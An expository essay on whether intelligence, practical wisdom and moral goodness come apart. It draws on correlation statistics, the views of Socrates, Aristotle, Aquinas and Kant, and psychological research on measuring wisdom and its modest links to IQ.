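# Intelligence, Wisdom and Moral Goodness: Whether They Come Apart

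## What it would mean for intelligence, wisdom and goodness to come apart

Philosophers have long asked whether being intelligent makes a person wiser or morally better, or whether someone can have one of these qualities without the others. Psychologists have gathered data on parts of this question since at least the 1940s. Ordinary life seems to suggest that people can have one without the others. We can easily picture a financier who runs a fraud for fifteen years, keeps thousands of forged account statements consistent and works out in advance what the auditors will ask. We can also picture a man who did badly at school, struggles with forms and percentages, and is the first to turn up when a neighbour falls ill.

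If such people exist, intelligence does not guarantee goodness, and people can be good without being very intelligent. In a population that contains both of these men, intelligent people could still be somewhat kinder or more honest than others on average, or somewhat less so. It is also unclear whether the financier, who may well die in prison, is intelligent in every sense of the word.

### Two senses of intelligence

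Psychologists have never agreed on one definition of intelligence. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a historical review of research on how the two relate, describes a long dispute over whether there is one general ability or several, and covers both narrow and very broad conceptions. In one of the broad conceptions, intelligence is shown mainly by reaching right answers, and the reviewers infer that whatever helps a person reach better answers about ethics will develop both intelligence and morality. A definition that broad connects intelligence to goodness by definition, whatever the data show. Two narrower senses avoid this problem because neither mentions morality.

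General intelligence, or g, is the ability that scores on different mental tests have in common. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes a later re-analysis of more than 400 studies, which found this pattern every time and a general component that accounted for around 40 per cent of the differences in people's performance. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, from skill at the particular test, and from luck on the day. Researchers don't know what produces the general component. IQ tests estimate g on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Psychologists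 also distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the store of learned knowledge such as vocabulary.

Philosophers often have instrumental rationality in mind instead, which is skill at choosing means to one's ends, whatever the ends are. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It is rational for that person to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to take no steps at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes fit together. Whether he ought to press it depends on whether a person's reasons come from what he happens to want or from what is worth wanting, and philosophers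 disagree about that. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" in roughly the instrumental sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

The two senses seem to pick out only partly the same people. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, argue that IQ tests leave out rational thinking, which they define as choosing well given one's goals and fitting one's beliefs to the evidence. In one of their examples, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered that the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5. Across many reasoning tasks, Stanovich and West found that performance had a correlation of roughly .20 to .35 with intelligence. (A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two measures rise and fall together.)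 In their university samples, the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of one's own side was almost independent of intelligence.

Other researchers find a closer link. A score on one puzzle is a noisy measure, so Burgoyne, Hambrick and Engle (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, used statistical methods to extract what several rationality tests had in common. In 331 people, this common factor correlated with general intelligence at .54, though some of the rationality tests did not reflect it. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reported on a study of twins in which rational decision-making correlated so closely with general intelligence that irrational choices might be little more than another sign of low intelligence. Researchers therefore disagree about the size of the overlap. Even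 at the higher of the two correlations, many people could score well on tests and manage their own affairs badly, and puzzles about probability are only a rough guide to how well someone pursues his ends over a lifetime.

### Wisdom, and the parts of goodness

We can provisionally define wisdom as good judgement about how to live and how to handle difficult human situations. This requires judging which ends are worth having, a requirement Aristotle made central.

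To ask which traits go with goodness, we first need to divide goodness into parts. In the early 1980s the American psychologist James Rest proposed that moral behaviour depends on four processes. Suppose a bookkeeper works at a care home that overcharges its residents. She first has to notice that a charge in the accounts is hurting somebody, which Rest called moral sensitivity. She has to decide what is right to do, which is moral judgement. She has to care about doing it more than she cares about keeping her job, which is moral motivation. Finally, she needs the persistence and practical skill to carry it through, which Rest discussed as moral character and others call implementation. If any of these processes fails, she will stay silent. The financier presumably notices the harm he does and could judge it correctly, but does not care enough to stop. The kind neighbour, in the bookkeeper's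 job, might care a great deal but never notice the overcharging.

Rest held that the four processes are distinct, so that being good at one does not make a person good at another. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) tested this on records from 385 dental students who had taken an ethics curriculum with a separate measure for each component. The correlations between the measures ran from -.08 to .34, which fits Rest's view. The test has weaknesses. Raters had disagreed so much about the sensitivity answers that the researchers rescored 120 randomly chosen portfolios. Students in a professional school also tend to get similar scores on measures like these, which lowers correlations. And the measure of implementation was performance on eight cases set as coursework, which is quite different from what a dentist does when not being graded.

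Noticing and judging depend partly on understanding, so one might expect intelligence to help with them. It is much less obvious why an ability to solve problems should make anyone care about the residents. Evidence that intelligent people are better at moral judgement does not show that they behave better. Most studies of conduct measure prosocial behaviour, meaning action that benefits others whatever its motive, so they count a donation made to impress a client the same as one made out of concern.

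### Four claims

Someone who says that intelligence and goodness "come apart" may be making any of four claims. The same four arise for wisdom.

1. The two are separable in concept: one can describe, without contradiction, a mind that has one and lacks the other. Argument has to settle this. An opponent would need to show, for example, that reasoning well already commits a reasoner to caring about other people.
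2. The two come apart in some actual people. One well-documented case is enough, provided that somebody has measured both sides, such as normal test scores alongside a clear failure of moral judgement, motivation or conduct. Researchers call this a dissociation: one capacity is intact and another is impaired.
3. The two are uncorrelated across people. Testing this takes large samples that cover the whole range of ability, with sound measures of both traits. Striking individuals are of no help.
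4. Raising one does not cause the other to rise. The best evidence would come from experiments that improve one trait in a randomly chosen group and then measure the other, or from events that come close to such an experiment, such as a reform that keeps some children in school for an extra year.

A real case of one trait without another shows that the two concepts are separable, because whatever has happened is possible. The reverse does not hold, because a mind that we can describe coherently may never have existed. A single real case also does not count against a correlation. One intelligent swindler refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees goodness, but intelligent people could still be more honest on average, just as men can be taller on average even though some women are tall.

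Two traits can be correlated without either affecting the other, because something else raises both. One trait can also affect the other without a correlation, if its effects cancel out. For example, intelligence might help people see when they are hurting someone but also help them get away with it.

Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster within the space of possible minds. People share most of their biology, and nearly all of them grow up among others who teach, praise and punish them. A correlation found among people could come from this shared biology and upbringing, so it does not show what must be true of every possible mind. A survey of human beings therefore could not refute the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Nor can we use the thesis to estimate how often clever people are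 cruel.

### Reading a correlation

Much of the human evidence consists of correlations (r) between about .1 and .3. To calculate r, a researcher expresses each person's score on each trait as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, multiplies the two numbers, and averages the products across everyone. People who are above average on both traits or below average on both raise r, while people who are above average on one and below average on the other lower it.

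Squaring r gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences on one trait that a straight-line prediction from the other can account for. Correlations of .1, .2 and .3 give 1, 4 and 9 per cent. At these levels, guessing everybody's goodness from their IQ would be almost as inaccurate as guessing the average every time. The percentages describe differences between people, so 4 per cent does not mean that intelligence makes up 4 per cent of anyone's goodness.

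Many readers find a probability easier to grasp. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, explain a measure that a researcher named Dunlap published in 1994. Pick two people at random. If both traits follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the more intelligent of the two is also higher on the other trait with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. The reason is geometrical. Plot the difference between the two people on one trait against their difference on the other. When r is zero, the plotted point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, and the two differences have the same sign half the time. A positive correlation stretches the cloud of possible points along the diagonal. Rescale the picture until the cloud is round again, and each of the two regions where the signs agree has widened from a right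 angle, π/2, to π/2 + arcsin(r). Two such angles out of a full circle of 2π give the formula.

*CL* (Wuensch, 2015), a teaching note on the same measure, lists its value for a range of correlations. The third column below uses those figures. The last column is calculated for people with an IQ of exactly 130, under the same assumption of normality.

| Correlation (r) | Shared variance | Chance that the more intelligent of two people is also higher on the other trait | Share of people with an IQ of 130 who are below average on the other trait |
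|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | 1% | 53% | 42% |
| .2 | 4% | 56% | 34% |
| .3 | 9% | 60% | 26% |
| .5 | 25% | 67% | 12% |

For comparison, the heights of fathers and sons correlated at .40 in data that the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1896, which gives 63 per cent. The last column matters most here. With a correlation of .3, which is "medium" by a common rule of thumb, about a quarter of very intelligent people would still be less good than the average person. A real link in the population is therefore compatible with there being many clever, unkind people.

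Small correlations can still matter. Deary and colleagues report that childhood intelligence correlates with later mortality at only about .15 to .2 in size. Yet an advantage of one standard deviation in intelligence goes with a 20 to 25 per cent lower risk of illness and death over the following decades, a difference that amounts to a great many people across a whole country.

Confounding is a recurring problem in the studies. It occurs when a third factor influences both traits and makes them rise together. Children from affluent homes may score higher on tests and, as adults, have more money to give away, so a researcher who looked only at IQ and donations would see a link that was partly due to wealth. Researchers usually correct for this by comparing people with similar incomes or schooling, but doing so can also remove part of the effect they want to measure. According to Deary and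 colleagues, intelligence probably leads people to stay in education longer, and education seems to have a smaller effect on intelligence in return. If education also made people more generous, comparing only people with equal schooling would hide one way that intelligence increased generosity.

The other problem is restricted range. Suppose that intelligence and some moral trait correlate at .3 in the whole population, and that a study recruits only people with IQs above 115, roughly the top sixth. Within that group the correlation drops to about .14, because the participants differ less in intelligence and other influences explain more of the variation in the moral trait. Many psychology studies use university students, so their correlations may be too low. Researchers can correct for this if they know how widely scores vary in the general population. Stanovich and West say that the gap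 they found between intelligence and rational thinking remains substantial after such a correction. Selection can also create a correlation that doesn't exist in the general population. If a college admits some applicants for their test scores and others for their record of service, for example, the two qualities may be negatively correlated among its students.

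## Cleverness and practical wisdom in Socrates, Aristotle and Kant

Socrates, who taught in Athens in the fifth century BC, held that nobody does wrong knowingly. If he was right, goodness is a kind of knowledge, and anyone who understood clearly enough how to live would live well. He wrote nothing himself. The arguments come from dialogues by his pupil Plato, who made him the main speaker, and scholars disagree about how much of them is Socrates' own. Aristotle, Plato's pupil, accepted only part of Socrates' view, and in doing so separated cleverness from practical wisdom.

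### Virtue as knowledge

In Plato's *Meno*, a young aristocrat called Meno claims that some people want bad things while knowing that they are bad. Socrates persuades him to take this back. With one premise added (the fourth), the argument runs as follows:

1. A person who wants something bad either believes that it is good or knows that it is bad.
2. If he believes that it is good, he really wants something good and has made a mistake about what is good.
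3. If he knows that it is bad, he knows that it will harm him and make him miserable. Nobody wants to be miserable, so nobody wants what he knows to be bad.
4. Wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer.
5. Anyone who does wrong has therefore failed to see that it is bad for him. Wrongdoing comes from ignorance, and a good person differs from others in having knowledge.

Someone could doubt the third premise, since people who hate themselves sometimes seem to seek their own misery. But most modern readers will reject the fourth. In the first three steps, "bad" means bad for the person who gets the thing. A thief might know that theft is bad for the owner and expect to profit from it himself. Socrates defends the missing premise in another dialogue, the *Gorgias*, where he argues that doing injustice is worse for a person than suffering it. Without that premise, the argument shows at most that nobody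 knowingly harms himself.

Socrates has another argument in the *Meno*, which does not rely on what people want. He starts from the premise that virtue always benefits the person who has it. Health, strength and wealth can do harm when people use them badly, and so can courage without good sense. Only wisdom makes all these things beneficial, so virtue must be wisdom, wholly or in part. The wisdom he has in mind is knowledge of what is good and bad for a human being. It can't be general intelligence, because he includes a quick mind and a good memory, which are close to what IQ tests measure, among the things that can do harm.

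This argument proves less than Socrates wants. Wisdom could be a necessary part of every virtue without being the whole of any of them, just as water is a necessary part of bread dough.

By the end of the dialogue, Socrates himself doubts that virtue is knowledge. If it were, people could teach it, yet good fathers often fail to pass it on. The Athenian statesman Themistocles had his son trained to throw a javelin while standing on a horse, but nobody ever called the son wise or good. Socrates then suggests that true opinion may guide action as well as knowledge does. A man who has never been to Larisa but has the right belief about the road will get travellers there as well as someone who knows the way. If so, people could act rightly without understanding why their actions are right.

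### Weakness of will

The obvious objection to Socrates is that people often do things they know they shouldn't. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*, which older translations call "incontinence".

Socrates answers the objection in Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Most people, he says, think that pleasure or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave. He asks what they mean when they say that pleasure overcame them. They would agree that drinking too much is bad only because it leads to illness and poverty, which are bad only because they are painful. So by "good" and "bad" they mean pleasant and painful, once they count all the consequences. "He did what he knew was bad because pleasure overcame him" then amounts to "he did what he knew was bad because something good overcame him", which Socrates finds ridiculous. It can only mean that the man accepted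 a large evil in exchange for a small good.

Plato's Socrates explains such bad choices by comparing how we judge pleasures with how we see objects. Objects look bigger when they are near, and so do pleasures and pains. Suppose that another hour of drinking will bring 3 units of pleasure and that tomorrow's sickness will bring 8 units of pain. At the bar, the sickness is far off and may seem like only 2. A person who had mastered what Socrates calls the art of measurement would correct for the distance and go home. Socrates concludes that being overcome by pleasure is simply ignorance.

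Many bad choices probably do happen this way, but the argument rests on two assumptions that one can reject. The first is that pleasure is the only good. Socrates invites people to name another, and nobody in the dialogue does, though many of us would suggest honesty or loyalty. The second is that people always choose what they judge best at the time. A drinker could correctly expect 3 units of pleasure and 8 of pain from another drink, and order it anyway. Socrates has shown that this is a bad choice, but not that the drinker must be unaware of that.

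Aristotle thought that Socrates's view plainly contradicted the facts. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC, he points out that the weak-willed person does not think he ought to act as he does until the passion comes over him. Aristotle then asks in what sense such a person knows better. He answers that someone can have knowledge without using it, or have a general rule in mind without applying it to the thing in front of him. For example, a diabetic looking at a cake holds the rule that he must not eat sweet things, but he also believes that sweet things are pleasant and sees that this cake is sweet. Because he has an appetite, he acts on the thought of pleasure and reaches for the cake.

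Aristotle says that passion also changes the body and leaves people in a condition like being asleep, mad or drunk. A diabetic may say "I shouldn't be eating this" as he eats without fully grasping what he is saying, just as a drunk man can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles without taking in what they mean.

Aristotle concedes a good deal to Socrates here. He concludes that passion does not overpower knowledge in the full sense, only a person's awareness of the particular case. Kraut (2018), in *Supplement to Aristotle's Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), explains that the weak-willed person loses an ordinary, low-level grasp of what to do, which counts as knowledge only in a loose sense. This grasp can lose its force because it was never much of an intellectual achievement.

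Aristotle's account fits people who lose their temper, but it is less convincing for someone who has decided to give up smoking and calmly walks to the shop for cigarettes the next morning. Aristotle accepts that some weak-willed people deliberate and then fail to stick to their decision. The claim that they are all half asleep seems exaggerated, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it if nothing the smoker says can count as evidence that he knows better.

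Intelligence does not prevent the problem on either view of the smoker. Aristotle writes that there is nothing "to prevent a clever man from being incontinent" (weak-willed), although a practically wise man cannot be. He compares the weak-willed man to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and the wicked man to a city that uses wicked laws.

### Why practical wisdom needs good ends

Aristotle defines practical wisdom (*phronesis*) in Book VI as a capacity to reason truly about what is good and bad for human beings, and to act on it. He gives the statesman Pericles as an example of someone who could see what was good for himself and for people in general.

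Practical wisdom differs from intellectual brilliance. According to Aristotle, the early philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras knew difficult and admirable things but did not know what was good for them. He adds that young people can become good mathematicians but do not seem to become practically wise, because wisdom takes experience of particular situations. Practical wisdom also differs from technical skill. We think better of a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose than of one who makes it by accident, but we think worse of someone who acts badly on purpose than of someone who does so by accident.

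In chapters 12 and 13, Aristotle asks why anyone needs practical wisdom, since a good person already does the right things and other people could take advice, as patients do from doctors. He answers that someone can do just acts without being just, for example because the law compels him. A just person chooses just acts for their own sake. To do this reliably, he needs both the right aim and the ability to find the means to it.

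Aristotle thinks that character provides our aim, and that cleverness (*deinotes*) is the ability to find and carry out the actions that achieve it. We praise cleverness when the aim is noble, but when the aim is bad we call it, in W. D. Ross's translation, "mere smartness". Cleverness is close to what philosophers now call instrumental rationality. Practical wisdom requires it, because someone who chooses hopeless means won't do much good, but practical wisdom also requires reasoning from the right aim.

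Aristotle argues that nobody can be practically wise without being good, because reasoning about how to act starts from a view of what is best, and wickedness deceives people about that. Suppose two people run care homes. One thinks the best outcome is for the residents to live comfortably while she earns a decent living, and she plans accordingly. The other thinks the best outcome is for him to retire rich, and concludes that he should overcharge the residents who never have visitors. He may make no mistake in working out the means, but he is wrong about what is best, so on Aristotle's account he isn't practically wise.

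The argument depends on whether bad people are blind to what is best. Aristotle argues that pleasure and pain distort only our judgements about what to do, and not, for example, our beliefs about the angles of a triangle. This seems right about many people. A man who has lived off fraud for years has a strong motive to believe that everybody cheats. Intelligence may not protect him much, since Stanovich and West found almost no link between intelligence and own-side bias in the students they studied.

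But this is only a tendency, and some people may see clearly what a decent life would be and not want it. Aristotle could reply that such a person doesn't understand what he is saying, like the drunk man reciting poetry. He could also say that a practically wise person, by definition, acts on what he sees. I find no third reply in these chapters. The second is safer, but it only clarifies what Aristotle means by wisdom, so we learn nothing new about bad people from it.

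Aristotle makes a parallel distinction about character. Some people are kind or brave from birth, and he calls these inborn dispositions, which children and animals also have, natural virtue. Without understanding, these dispositions can do harm, just as a strong man who cannot see falls harder. A kind man might lend his savings to a friend who gambles, and leave both of them worse off. Natural virtue becomes virtue in the strict sense only when practical wisdom guides it. Aristotle therefore thinks Socrates was right to say that the virtues require practical wisdom, but wrong to say that they are nothing else.

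This looks circular, because if people need virtue to become wise and wisdom to become virtuous, it is hard to see how anyone could start. Aristotle's answer comes from his account of upbringing in Book II, where he argues that we become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. A child can share her toys because her parents tell her to, long before she understands fairness. With practice she comes to enjoy sharing, and with experience she learns when it helps and when it doesn't. Her character and judgement improve together gradually, so she doesn't need to perfect one before she begins to develop the other.

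The answer works only if the child has parents or laws that already point her in roughly the right direction. A very clever child who grows up among thieves practices the wrong acts, and on Aristotle's account her cleverness will not correct this.

Aristotle also concludes that anyone who has practical wisdom has all the virtues. One defense is that situations rarely call for only one virtue. A soldier who is brave but greedy, for instance, will misjudge which risks are worth taking when there is something to loot. In the *Protagoras*, however, Protagoras objects that people can be unjust, dissolute and ignorant and still be extremely brave. Aristotle would say that such people have only natural courage. That reply protects his claim from every apparent counterexample, but it also means that hardly anyone is virtuous in the strict sense. For example, a judge who is scrupulously fair in court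 but a coward everywhere else would not count as just.

### Aquinas on false prudence

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas adopted Aristotle's concept of practical wisdom and called it prudence. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he considers the objection that sinners must be capable of prudence, because many of them deliberate well. He replies that the word has three senses. The first is false prudence, which belongs to someone who arranges things well for an evil end, in the way that we can speak of "a good robber". The second is effective reasoning within a narrower domain, such as a good businessman or sailor might have. *Treatise on Prudence*, a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, calls this "limited prudence", and a good or a bad person could have it. The third is complete prudence, which directs a whole life towards a good end, and no sinner has it.

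Aquinas also distinguishes two faults that Aristotle groups together as "mere smartness." A person with what Aquinas calls prudence of the flesh pursues an end that only appears good. A crafty person uses deceitful means, and can do so even for a good end. For example, a charity director is crafty if they invent a starving child to raise money for children who really are starving.

Good people can also lack skill. Aquinas says that every virtuous person deliberates well about matters of virtue, but perhaps not about trade or war. On this view, someone can be good, and wise about how to live, but bad with money.

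### Kant on talents and the good will

Immanuel Kant reached a similar view of cleverness without tying goodness to wisdom. He begins *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that only a good will is good without limitation. A good will is roughly a commitment to doing what is right because it is right. Understanding, wit and judgement, like courage and persistence, are good in many respects, but they can become extremely harmful when the person using them has a bad will. A scoundrel who stays calm is more dangerous than one who panics, and Kant thinks we also find him more detestable.

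Kant and Aristotle disagree more sharply about good people who are not clever. Kant holds that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing, provided the person tried everything in his power. He also thinks a person does not need to be very clever to see what duty requires. To decide whether he may make a promise he does not intend to keep, he need only ask whether he could want everyone to do the same. For Kant, then, the neighbour who struggles with forms can be as good as anybody, whereas Aristotle would credit him only with natural virtue until he learned to foresee the effects of his loans.

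Kant's view seems fairer to people who mean well and have little ability. But he underestimates how hard moral questions are. Someone deciding whether to move a confused parent into a care home may have an entirely good will and still need a great deal of judgement.

### The adviser who gives good advice and lives badly

A solicitor whose clients rightly trust his advice might also have been stealing from an elderly client for years. He persuades two brothers fighting over a will that they will miss each other more than the money, and he tells a minister to admit a mistake before the newspapers find it. He is a harder case than the financier because he not only finds means to his clients' ends, but often sees that they want the wrong things and tells them so.

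Socrates would have to say that the solicitor does not know what is good, or he would not steal. The dialogues suggest two ways he could still give good advice. He may have true opinions without knowledge, like the guide who has never been to Larisa. Or he may measure well only at a distance, so that the brothers' money looks its proper size to him while the old woman's looks enormous.

Aristotle would call the solicitor weak-willed and half-wicked if he keeps resolving to stop stealing, and wicked and clever if he believes that stealing is the best way for him to live. He is not practically wise in either case, because practical wisdom includes acting well. Aristotle would call what the solicitor does in his office understanding, the ability to judge soundly what another person says about practical matters. He says that understanding only judges, whereas practical wisdom gives commands.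 But he also says that we credit the same people with both, so he does not seem to have expected many men like the solicitor.

Aquinas would call the solicitor's planning of the thefts false prudence and his forging of the accounts craftiness. He could still grant the solicitor limited prudence about wills and quarrels, because he denies good counsel only to the sinner "as such", meaning in the matters where the sinner does wrong. The case is easiest for Kant, who can say that the solicitor has excellent judgement, which is a talent of the mind, but lacks a good will.

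All four can agree that the solicitor is intelligent but not good. They disagree about whether he is wise, and much of that disagreement is about what the word means. By Aristotle's definition, a person cannot be wise without being good, because someone who lacks good ends is not wise however well he advises others. If "wisdom" means only good judgement about human difficulties, which is nearer to what modern psychological tests are meant to measure, then the solicitor is wise even though he is bad.

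Even if everybody adopted the same definition, they would still disagree about whether vice distorts judgement, as Aristotle thought. If he is right, the solicitor's advice should be worst on questions closest to his own crime, such as whether a client should report a relative who has been taking money from their mother. If the solicitor answers that question as well as he answers the others, then a bad man can see clearly what a good man would do.

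## What psychologists measure as wisdom, and how it relates to intelligence

The solicitor who advises others well while stealing from a client is wise by some definitions and not by others, and psychologists have to choose a definition when they design a test of wisdom. The first formal definition and test appeared in 1990. In *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2022) write that there are now almost as many definitions as there are teams studying the subject. The solicitor would probably score high on some of the tests, but on others he could do so only by lying about himself.

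### How the tests work

Paul Baltes's group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin developed the 1990 test, which psychologists call the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm. The group thought of wisdom as a kind of expertise, like a doctor's, except that its subject is how to live and its problems have no single correct answer. Participants hear a short problem about an invented person and think aloud about what that person could consider and do. In one problem, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away.

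Trained raters then mark the transcript from 1 to 7 on each of five criteria:

- factual knowledge about human nature and the course that lives usually take
- practical knowledge of how to handle decisions and give advice
- awareness of context, such as the person's age, circumstances and culture
- tolerance of other people's values
- recognition that nobody has all the relevant information, and some idea of how to cope with that

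A participant who says the girl is too young and her parents should forbid the marriage will get low marks, even if he is right. Another will get much higher marks if she wonders whether the girl is seriously ill, pregnant, or living somewhere that people commonly marry at her age, suggests finding out what the girl hopes marriage will change, and admits that she can't say much more from a single sentence.

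The fourth criterion fits awkwardly with Aristotle's practical wisdom, which requires a correct view of which ends are worth having. *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013) gives a model answer in which the speaker says that in conflicts over values there is never one person who is "right". Someone who said that one side's aims were simply bad might lose marks. Raters judge only what people say about a stranger's problem, so the solicitor could score very well.

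Other researchers ask people to describe themselves. The sociologist Monika Ardelt designed the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, which has 39 statements about reflection ("I always try to look at all sides of a problem"), thinking and compassion ("Sometimes I feel a real compassion for everyone"). She worded many of them so that a wise person should disagree, such as the claim that ignorance is bliss. Another questionnaire, the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, covers difficult experiences, reminiscence, openness, humour and the handling of emotions. A third, the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory, covers inner peace and a sense of belonging to something larger.

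Questionnaires are cheap to run, but self-ratings are an odd way to measure wisdom. Wise people should know their own faults and may rate themselves low, while a fool may sincerely believe that he sees all sides of every problem.

A third approach measures wise reasoning, which means thinking that shows intellectual humility, weighs other perspectives, allows for change and seeks compromise. Brienza and Grossmann (2017), in *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, measured it in two ways. In one, people read real letters to an advice columnist about quarrels between siblings, friends or spouses. They then told an interviewer how the story would develop and why, how it would end, and what the people involved should do. Two coders scored the answers from 1 to 3 for each feature. In the other, people recalled a recent conflict of their own in detail and rated 21 statements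 about how they had thought at the time. People probably find it harder to flatter themselves about a particular argument with a particular friend than about their character in general, though they can also remember an argument in their own favour.

More recently, Kristjánsson, Darnell and colleagues have built tests directly on Aristotle's concept of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. They divide it into four functions: noticing what matters morally in a situation, weighing conflicting demands (such as honesty and loyalty), having an overall view of a good life, and aligning one's emotions with one's judgement. The solicitor could manage the first two for his clients, but he would probably fail the third, because the tests include a commitment to being a good person as part of practical wisdom.

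### How well the tests agree

These tests do not seem to all measure the same quality, since a person could easily score among the wisest on one and below average on another. Glück and colleagues compared the tests in Austria with 47 people whom others had nominated as wise and 123 people from the general population. The Three-Dimensional and Self-Assessed scales correlated at only .26, and the Berlin test correlated with the three questionnaires at between .23 and .30.

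Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, still think wisdom is real despite this. They compare their colleagues to the blind men in the Indian story who each touch one part of an elephant and disagree about what an elephant is. They describe a study in which raters used four theories of wisdom to score the same interviews about hard times in people's lives. The ratings correlated at .70 to .80, although the corresponding tests mostly correlated below .30. They conclude that the theories are compatible and that the low correlations are due to the tests. Another possibility is that raters give a thoughtful, well-told story a high score whichever criteria they use.

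### Correlations with intelligence

Glück and colleagues also measured their participants' fluid intelligence with a pattern-completion test of inductive reasoning, and their crystallised intelligence with a vocabulary test. A separate questionnaire measured empathy, in the sense of concern for people in trouble. The correlations were as follows.

| Test of wisdom | Inductive reasoning | Vocabulary | Empathy |
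|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | -.15 | .18 | .39 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | .22 | .14 | .26 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | -.02 | .12 | .28 |
| Berlin Wisdom Paradigm | .10 | .13 | -.01 |

All the correlations with intelligence are weak. Those for the Self-Assessed scale were no longer statistically significant once the researchers took age into account. The largest, .22 between reasoning and the Three-Dimensional scale, remained significant. With a correlation of that size, the better reasoner of two people would also score higher on the scale about 57 per cent of the time.

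The figures for the Berlin test are less certain than they look. To save money, the researchers transcribed and rated the answers of only 94 people. With a sample that small, an observed correlation of .10 is compatible with a true one from about -.1 to .3. Each person also answered only one problem, and pairs of student raters agreed only moderately (their marks correlated at .47 to .72). Both add measurement error, which pushes correlations towards zero.

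*How Wisdom Emerges from Intellectual Development* (Demetriou, Liakos and Kizilyürek, 2021) reviews earlier work and gives a higher figure, a correlation of around .3 between measures of intelligence and of wisdom. Dong and colleagues set out to calculate an average correlation from 16 articles and unpublished projects that had measured both. They predicted that it would be small and positive, and larger for performance tests than for questionnaires, because a difficult task draws on people's best thinking. They report that openness to new experience and well-being correlated with both kinds of test, but they do not list intelligence among the traits that did. A correlation of .3 therefore seems to be near the top of the range, rather than what one should expect from any given test of wisdom.

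Intelligence and wisdom could be weakly correlated overall but more strongly connected among people of low intelligence. Glück and Weststrate think that people probably need a certain amount of intelligence to act wisely in difficult situations and to learn from them, but that more intelligence beyond this threshold is unlikely to help. If so, no one of very low intelligence would be wise, while more intelligent people would be found at every level of wisdom.

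The Austrian data are consistent with this idea but give it little support. The people nominated as wise had larger vocabularies than the others but were no better at inductive reasoning. We would expect this if the participants were above the threshold, but also if fluid intelligence made no difference to wisdom. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need participants with low intelligence, who are less likely to volunteer for two long interviews.

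Even if a study found no one with low intelligence and high wisdom scores, the result would be hard to interpret, because people have to be articulate to score well on the Berlin test or in an interview about conflicts. When Brienza and Grossmann compared people of similar ability and education, those who spoke at greater length got higher scores for wise reasoning. A neighbour who struggles with forms might know when to leave a grieving widow alone and when to knock on her door, but say nothing a rater could score.

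### What the empathy results imply

People who scored high on the questionnaires also described themselves as more empathetic, but people who did well on the Berlin test did not. With about 90 participants, chance alone could have put the correlation between Berlin scores and self-rated empathy anywhere from roughly -.2 to .2, so that link is unlikely to be as strong as those for the questionnaires.

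Part of the explanation may be that the questionnaires contain statements about caring for others, whereas raters on the Berlin test give no marks for compassion. Other factors must matter too, because a third of the statements on the Three-Dimensional scale are about compassion, yet it had the lowest correlation with empathy of the three. The Self-Assessed scale had the highest, although it is mostly about the person's own past, feelings and sense of humour.

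Self-flattery may account for some of the rest. Glück and colleagues cite an earlier study in which scores on the Self-Assessed scale correlated at .26 with a measure of how far people deceive themselves about their good qualities. People who think well of themselves will tend to agree that they are wise and kind. But some parts of the questionnaires were unrelated or even negatively related to each other, which we would not expect if everyone were simply rating themselves highly.

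The Berlin test did correlate modestly (.27) with how well people said they could read and manage other people's emotions. Those who gave wise answers claimed more skill with other people's feelings but no more concern for them. We would expect the solicitor, if honest, to answer the same way. The sample is small and both measures of feeling are self-reported, but the result fits the view that someone can understand human difficulties without caring much about the people who have them.

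### Education and social class

Schooling and money could mask or create a link between intelligence and wisdom, and Brienza and Grossmann looked at both factors. They had 199 Michigan adults, from the unemployed poor to the affluent, take tests of fluid and crystallised ability and discuss the letters to the advice columnist. Among people with similar schooling and fluid ability, those who scored about one standard deviation higher in crystallised ability scored, on average, about a third of a standard deviation higher in wise reasoning. The researchers report no such link for fluid ability.

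By contrast, people who had not been to college scored about 0.4 of a standard deviation higher than those who had, after the researchers adjusted for ability, gender and the number of words each person spoke. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.8. Scores did not differ significantly among people with some college, a full degree and a postgraduate degree.

The Michigan result suggests that people without degrees reason more wisely than we would predict from their vocabulary and general knowledge. It doesn't show that they are wiser overall, because they scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on crystallised ability than the postgraduates did. By the estimate above, that gap would lower their wise reasoning by about half a standard deviation, which roughly cancels their advantage of 0.4.

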